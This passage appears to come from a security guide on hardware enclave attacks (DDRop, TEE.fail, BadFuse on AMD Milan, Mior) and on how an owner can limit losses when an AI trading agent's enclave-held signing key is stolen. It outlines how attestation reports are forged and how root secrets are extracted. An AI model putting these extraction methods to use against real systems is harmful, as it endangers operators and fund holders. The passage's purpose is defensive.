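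DDRop can forge a measurement without stealing an attestation key. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any code he likes, then uses the corrupted page table to replace its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. When the virtual machine requests a report, Intel's software signs the false measurement. This works in both of TDX's modes because the attacker is tampering with his own virtual machine, whose data are encrypted with his own key. De Meulemeester and colleagues also report interfering with protected virtual machines on AMD, but their forged measurement is specific to TDX.

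### The AMD attack that needs no physical access

An attacker can sometimes break the enclave hardware without opening the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret of an AMD EPYC 7413. This processor belongs to Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server chips and the first with SEV-SNP. Their attacker has full control of the host and can replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which a server's remote-management system usually allows.

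AMD designed the chip so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise newer versions. Each chip has a secret *S*, and each firmware version has a security number *v* from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip derives the secret for a version by hashing *S* repeatedly:

*K*ᵥ = *H*²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*).

The secret for version 10 is *S* hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is *S* hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 10 can therefore forge reports for version 10 and earlier, and an owner can protect himself by requiring version 11. But an attacker who obtains *S* can compute the secret for every version.

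Shen and Qin obtained it in two stages. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the chip's security processor. On Milan, AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result. The researchers chose a different decryption key, which turned validly signed firmware into a different program. AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 and raised the version number, so breaking the old firmware should have yielded only the old version's secret.

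The second stage, BadFuse, removes that protection. The chip stores *S* in fuses, switches that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD prevents the firmware from reading these fuses but not from setting them. Software can set one fuse, restart the machine and check whether the derived key has changed, which happens only if the fuse was 0. Repeating this for all 256 fuses reveals the secret. Shen and Qin also describe a second method, in which the attacker makes the chip accept firmware he has signed himself and labelled version 255.

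With *S*, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released, so requiring the latest firmware on a Milan machine does not protect an owner. Some cloud companies sign reports with their own key, but this does not help either, because they deliver the key to the chip over a channel that *S* also protects. As with TEE.fail, the attacker needs only one Milan machine of his own.

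MilanLaunchy became public in May 2026, after a delay that AMD had requested. AMD said BadFuse required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is a weak argument for anyone who relies on Milan. Shen and Qin point out that the faulty startup code is permanently part of the chip and that nothing stops an attacker from reinstalling the old firmware, so the first stage of the attack will always be available. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy on those chips.

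Other software attacks have broken SEV-SNP. *Mior* (September 2026) corrupts the routing inside the processor while SEV-SNP is starting up. The reads and writes that the security processor uses to set up the memory protections go instead to a device that the attacker controls. The startup checks still succeed, and a malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that protected virtual machines leave in the processor's cache.

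*StackWarp* describes an attack that also worked on fully patched Zen 5 processors. The researchers used it to recover an RSA private key and bypass a password check, though Ethereum accounts use a different algorithm from RSA. The attack requires two programs to share a processor core, an option the host can turn off. In 2024, *CacheWarp* showed that attackers can also exploit stale memory without an interposer, by using software to make AMD's protected virtual machines return to old data. Shen and Qin say that AMD has issued updates against both attacks.

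Intel's TDX has had software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes two that let an attacker infer parts of the memory of the TDX module, Intel's software for managing protected virtual machines. In one, a malicious virtual machine could learn a single bit at a time. This gives an attacker much less than the complete forgery possible on Milan, but the module's memory is sensitive and the attack can be repeated.

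An attacker could exploit these flaws by taking over the host's software remotely, without help from a corrupt technician. Unlike the interposer attacks, most of them can be patched, and a policy engine's owner can use attestation to check whether a machine has the patch, provided nobody has stolen the secret that attestation relies on.

### What TEE.fail showed on BuilderNet

Chuang and colleagues' most relevant test for a trader involved BuilderNet, which constructs Ethereum blocks. A block builder chooses which transactions go into a block and in what order. It sees orders before they execute, so a dishonest builder can buy ahead of them. BuilderNet runs all its builders in TDX, and anyone can compare their measurements with the published code. According to the researchers, BuilderNet processes millions of dollars each month.

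Researchers have shown that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The vault's owner might send his agent's trades to a builder like BuilderNet to keep them out of the public pool of pending transactions. An operator able to read those trades could buy just ahead of them, and only the vault's price check would limit the loss.

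Flashbots, one of BuilderNet's developers, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production instance in a laboratory. It says the attacks do not let anyone trade ahead of users on the real system and require no change to its threat model, the list of attackers a system is supposed to withstand. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiment shows what an operator with physical access to a BuilderNet machine could do, and Flashbots says its restrictions on operators prevent such attacks. If so, BuilderNet's users depend on those restrictions as well as on TDX.

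### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work. Intel repeated in its statement on TEE.fail that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Red Hot Cyber reports that both companies gave this answer about Battering RAM, and that the chip designer Arm said its enclave technology does not cover physical access either.

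The researchers reply that many users buy enclaves because they do not want to trust the person who has the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the technology's purpose as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues find the gap between intended and actual use widest in blockchain projects. Server enclaves are meant for data centres whose operators provide physical security, but many blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. The operator whom the enclave is supposed to restrain is then also responsible for its physical security.

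Equipment costs no longer deter anyone with access to the machine, though some projects had argued that such attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. An earlier study put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and simple soldering irons. DDRop's parts cost less than $400, the amount a hijacked agent could lose the vault in a day.

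Physical access is still a real obstacle in a well-run data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be a technician or contractor with access to the racks, could plant an interposer while the server was being delivered, or could have legal authority to gain access. They do not report that anyone has used these routes. After a single visit, the attacker can carry out the DDRop attack entirely in software.

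The makers are right that they never promised to resist these attacks, and an owner who relies on the physical security of a large cloud company's data center loses little of the protection he was entitled to expect. For other owners, the researchers' concern is justified. If an unknown operator runs the vault's policy engine on SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, the hardware does not reliably protect the signing key from that operator. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors with an update, so new firmware will not solve the problem.

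### AWS Nitro Enclaves

The researchers attacked Intel's and AMD's enclave features. Their summaries don't mention any tests on AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Turnkey and Coinbase keep customers' keys. Amazon signs Nitro's attestations, so an attacker can't forge them with a stolen Intel or AMD attestation key.

An attacker also cannot buy a Nitro server and experiment on it at home, as someone could to extract an attestation key with TEE.fail or BadFuse. The attacker would have to get into one of Amazon's buildings. Nitro might not resist an interposer there, because an enclave's signing key has to be in the server's memory while the program uses it. Without a published test, nobody outside Amazon can say how hard the key would be to read.

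Nitro also has weaknesses that attackers can exploit without physical access. In a 2024 guide to Nitro's attack surface, Trail of Bits advises developers to protect their programs against side channels and to handle random numbers and the clock carefully. If a policy engine signs with a predictable nonce *k*, anyone who reads the blockchain can compute its private key, whatever hardware the engine runs on.

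## Limiting the loss when the enclave is broken

Owners cannot be sure that an enclave will keep its signing key secret, but they can work out in advance how much money a thief could take with the key. The amount depends mostly on the wallet that accepts the key.

### What a stolen key is worth under each design

Suppose an attacker has copied the signing key for the $200,000 vault. He signs transactions on his own computer, so the policy engine never receives them. The owner notices after three days.

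| Wallet design | Loss on the first day | Loss after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain account | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Smart account whose limits the stolen key can change | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Smart account with limits only the owner can change, but no price check | Up to $40,000 | Up to $120,000 |
| The same account with an on-chain price check | Up to about $400 | Up to about $1,200 |

An attacker who steals the key to a plain account can send himself all the money at once. A smart account is no safer if the stolen key can be used to change its limits, because the attacker can remove them first. A user can create this weakness by accident, for instance by making the agent's key the only owner of a Safe.

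When only the owner can change the limits, the attacker cannot withdraw funds, but he can still trade up to $40,000 a day. Without a price check, he can keep nearly all of that. The price check cuts this to 1%, or $400 a day.

The $1,200 figure assumes the reference price is correct and the contract has no bugs. An attacker who can raise the reference price by 10% could take $12,000 in the three days. If a bug disables the price check, the loss could be $120,000 again, and the owner could lose everything if a bug lets the session key change the limits.

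### Limits that don't depend on the enclave

The contract must not rely on the enclave for any data it uses to limit what the enclave's key can do. Suppose the vault holds 80 WETH, worth $200,000, and its contract takes the reference price from a message signed by the enclave. An attacker who signs a price of $25 per WETH can buy all 80 for $1,980 in one trade that passes every check.

The same problem arises if the enclave supplies the daily total, or if the contract raises a limit whenever it receives a valid attestation. The contract can safely let the enclave lower a limit or pause trading, because a thief could use that power only to obstruct the agent.

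Oasis, a blockchain for private data, says a machine can join the committee that manages the network's keys only with governance approval, and that operators of its main private-contract system must be validators with at least 5 million ROSE, the network's token, at stake. The blockchain enforces both conditions, so a forged attestation is not enough to join. Oasis credits this design with protecting it from the 2025 attacks. But it also says that its most critical parts used an older version of SGX with different memory encryption, which the attacks did not affect, so the episode does not show how much the on-chain conditions helped.

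Other projects can't rely on the older hardware for long. Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX that resisted these attacks, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that TDX will eventually replace the server version.

### When several protections fail together

If an owner runs the agent, the policy engine and the signer in three enclaves that all use TDX, one flaw in TDX can expose all three, which is called a correlated failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking each enclave in a year. The chance of losing both the policy engine and the signer would be 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, if the failures were independent, but 2% if the same flaw breaks both.

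Separate enclaves help limit the damage from a bug in one program. For example, a flaw in Turnkey's Parser would not by itself reveal a key held in its Signer. But both run on Amazon's Nitro system, so separating them does not protect against a failure of Nitro.

Unrelated projects can also share a point of failure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Automata, a company whose contracts verify Intel attestations on 11 blockchains. The TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation that passed Automata's check on a test network. Any project that relied only on that check to admit machines would have admitted a machine with the forged attestation.

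If the vault's price source also relies on TDX, an attacker who can break TDX might obtain the source's signing key and falsify the reference price. The owner should choose a source that doesn't depend on the same hardware.

### Second signatures and split keys

The vault's contract could require two signatures on each swap, one from a policy engine on TDX and one from an engine on Nitro. A thief with only one key could not make a swap. Each engine must check the request itself, because a second engine that signs whatever the first one approves adds no protection. Yu and colleagues have run PASS on both systems, so a policy engine can work on hardware from different makers. However, two copies of the same program have the same bugs.

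The two machines should also have different operators. DDRop, the attack that discards memory writes, works against both Intel and AMD, so a technician with access to an Intel server and an AMD server could attack both.

If both signatures are required, an outage at either service stops trading. Requiring any two of three signatures avoids this but requires a third service. A second signature also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from making swaps that the rules permit, because both engines will approve them. For the example vault, a second signature would prevent a loss of at most $400 a day, which may not justify paying for another service.

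It would be worth more for the plain account with 50,000 USDC, where nothing else limits a thief. A plain account accepts only one signature, so the owner would have to split the key instead. In a simple scheme, he picks a random number *a* and gives three holders the shares

*f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3), where *f*(*x*) = *d* + *ax* mod *n*.

Here *d* is the private key and *n* is the public constant used in Ethereum's signatures. One share reveals nothing about *d*, but any two determine it. For example, 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = *d* mod *n*.

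If the holders sent their shares to one enclave to rebuild the key, an attacker who had broken that enclave could copy the key. Privy's design has this weakness because its enclave combines two shares for each request. In threshold signing, the holders compute the signature together, and nobody ever has the whole key. *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, a guide by the security firm Hacken to responding to the 2025 attacks, recommends threshold signing as a long-term change. It adds delay and network traffic because the holders have to exchange messages for each signature.

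*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains why adding operators without splitting the key makes theft easier. When five operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a false result, but if they all hold the same key, a thief can steal it from any of them.

### Short-lived keys and delayed transfers

A session key that expires limits the loss even if the owner never notices the theft. At $400 a day, a thief could take $12,000 with a key that lasts 30 days but only $2,800 with one that lasts seven. Short-lived keys work best against a thief who had access only once. If his interposer is still in the server, he may be able to copy the next key too.

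The owner must also register each new key, which means using his own key more often. He could avoid this by letting the contract register any key that comes with a valid attestation, but then an attacker with a forged attestation could register a key too.

Delays suit payments better than trades. If an agent pays suppliers, its wallet could hold any payment above $1,000 for 24 hours so that the owner can cancel it. The contract has to enforce the delay, since a thief with the key can bypass one in the policy engine. The contract also needs a daily limit on the total of smaller payments, or the thief could send many payments of $999. A swap delayed by 24 hours would execute at a price the agent had not considered, so the vault should not delay its trades.

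### Known data centres

Interposer attacks require physical access to the server, so an owner can reduce the risk by accepting only machines in well-guarded buildings. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google protects its data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access controls. But an attestation may not show that a machine is in one of those data centres. Microsoft Azure adds its own signature to attestations, and Amazon signs those from Nitro. The post reports finding no such signature from Google on ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX server at home and get an attestation that looked the same.

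The owner also has to trust the cloud company, and choosing from a few large companies concentrates the risk. According to the post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These demands for records can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The post also says, without proof, that Intel and AMD may keep root keys that a government could demand. Splitting a key between operators in different countries would make such demands less useful.

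A guarded building does not stop software attacks such as *Mior* or the attack by Shen and Qin on AMD's Milan chips, because an intruder who controls the host can carry them out remotely.

### TEE Anchor and other proofs of location

Several methods let someone vouch for a particular machine.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | Covers only SEV-SNP, and the Milan attack defeats it |
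| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security component called a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and takes longer |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members inspect machines | Someone has to verify each processor |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that runs the machine | The owner must trust that organization's physical security |

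*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026 by Ao Sakurai of Acompany, works with Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves. It uses each processor's unique Chip ID. Suppose a hosting company runs the vault's policy engine. The company's administrator reads the Chip ID from a certificate or report that traces back to the chip's maker, then issues a certificate containing the ID and signed by the company.

The vault's owner first verifies the enclave's attestation as usual, then checks the hosting company's certificate and compares the Chip ID in it with the one in the attestation or the maker's certificate. If the IDs differ, the owner rejects the machine.

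Requiring the hosting company to certify each server's Chip ID stops an attacker who extracts an attestation key from a server he keeps at home. He can sign a report containing any measurement, but the maker's certificate ties his key to his own chip, which the hosting company has not certified. If he copies the company's certificate for another machine, the Chip ID in it won't match his chip's. Sakurai uses the Chip ID rather than the attestation key because attestation keys change with each security update, so the company would have to issue new certificates every time.

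If the company sells a machine or suspects an attack, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip's maker. Sakurai's software makes checking the list of revoked certificates optional, but the vault's owner should always check it.

The extra verification took 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX, while reading a TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The check was fast in these tests, but Sakurai did not test it against real attacks.

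TEE Anchor assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the organization's machines, and its threat model excludes poor management and tampering before delivery. For example, an attacker could extract a server's attestation key and then sell the server to the hosting company. If the company certified the server's Chip ID, the attacker could keep forging reports that matched it. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's identity before use where the hardware allows it, and leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

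The certificate names an organization but not a building, so it would remain valid even if the company moved the server to an unguarded office. It would also remain valid if a remote intruder broke the chip with software. TEE Anchor is a real improvement for an owner who would otherwise rely on an unknown operator, but it offers much less to one who bought an enclave because he distrusted the hosting company. That owner now has to trust the company's certificate.

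### What projects changed after the 2025 attacks

After the WireTap attack on its test network, Secret Network suspended admission of new machines, limited the network to an allowlist of known ones and replaced its master secret. It said it had no evidence that anyone else had copied the old secret. Replacing a secret protects later data, but not data that a thief has already decrypted.

The network later partly reopened. According to Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model*, machines on Azure can join freely, while others need a governance vote or a place on the allowlist. If a firmware update or new motherboard changes a machine's identifier, an honest operator has to register it again.

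Phala (2025) shut down its SGX machines on September 30 and replaced them with TDX, saying that WireTap had not been shown to work on TDX and that TDX was hardened against physical attacks on the memory bus. Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX using the same kind of physical access. Phala then said that its customers were safe because its servers were in guarded data centres. An owner should not assume that newer hardware is safe just because researchers have not yet published an attack on it.

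Crust, a storage network that WireTap's researchers also attacked, emphasized that the attack would be hard to carry out. DePIN Hub's *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025) summarizes Crust's position that the blockchain's consensus protects users' tokens and that extra copies protect their files. Extra copies prevent the loss of a file but do not keep it secret.

Secret, Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion backed Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which operators verify each other's machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only the scheme's human inspections were working, and that contracts had no way to check the results. It also reports that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than accepting any machine with a valid attestation.

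### Changes to the enclave's software

Software can make encrypted memory harder to read. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap's researchers suggest putting enough randomness into each encrypted block. If a program stores a fresh random number beside each secret value, the same value produces a different ciphertext every time, so the attacker can't compile a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values. Developers would have to rewrite the code that handles keys, and the random numbers take up memory.

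This would not stop an attacker who restores old memory, because an old block still decrypts correctly with its old random number. Two researchers at the security company Fortanix reported to Intel a potential attack that uses an interposer to replay old memory. Intel considers it out of scope, like the other interposer attacks, but says the cryptographic integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM.

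### What to do after a suspected break

The owner may suspect a break because a trade has no matching request, because researchers have published an attack on his hardware, or because the server shut down without explanation. He should not wait for proof, since the vault loses only some trading time if the alarm is false, and a clean attestation does not show that the key is safe. DDRop's attack on another customer's virtual machine, for example, leaves the victim's attestation status unchanged.

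1. Revoke the session key in the vault's contract.
2. Pause trading. This also stops any other session key that the attacker has managed to register. If the owner can reach the pause key sooner than his own key, he should pause first.
3. Move any funds that the contract's limits do not protect. The vault's money can stay where it is if the owner's key was never in the enclave and he still trusts the contract. Otherwise, he should withdraw it to an address whose key he created on other hardware.
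4. Replace every secret that the enclave held, including API keys and passwords for data services. Restoring the old keys from a backup would restore the thief's access too.
5. Attest the new enclave, preferably on hardware that the suspected attack does not affect. The owner should repeat all his checks, including who runs the machine, before he registers its key and resumes trading.

The key to a plain account can't be revoked, so the owner should empty that account first. In the example, the thief could take all 50,000 USDC from the plain account while the owner saved $400 in the vault. Moving the tokens also protects them from permits that the thief has signed but not yet used. A thief who sees the transfer in the public pool could outbid it, just as he could outbid a revocation. A private service avoids the pool, but BuilderNet runs on TDX, so the owner should not count on it to keep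 the transfer secret if the suspected flaw is in TDX.

Hacken recommends a similar response for whole networks. In the first 48 hours, they should stop admitting machines, keep only those already vetted, and replace secrets. Over the next two weeks, they can readmit machines one at a time with explicit approval. Hacken also recommends repeating attestation regularly, for example every hour. This can detect outdated firmware or a changed program, but not the theft of a key if the thief copied it and left the machine unchanged.
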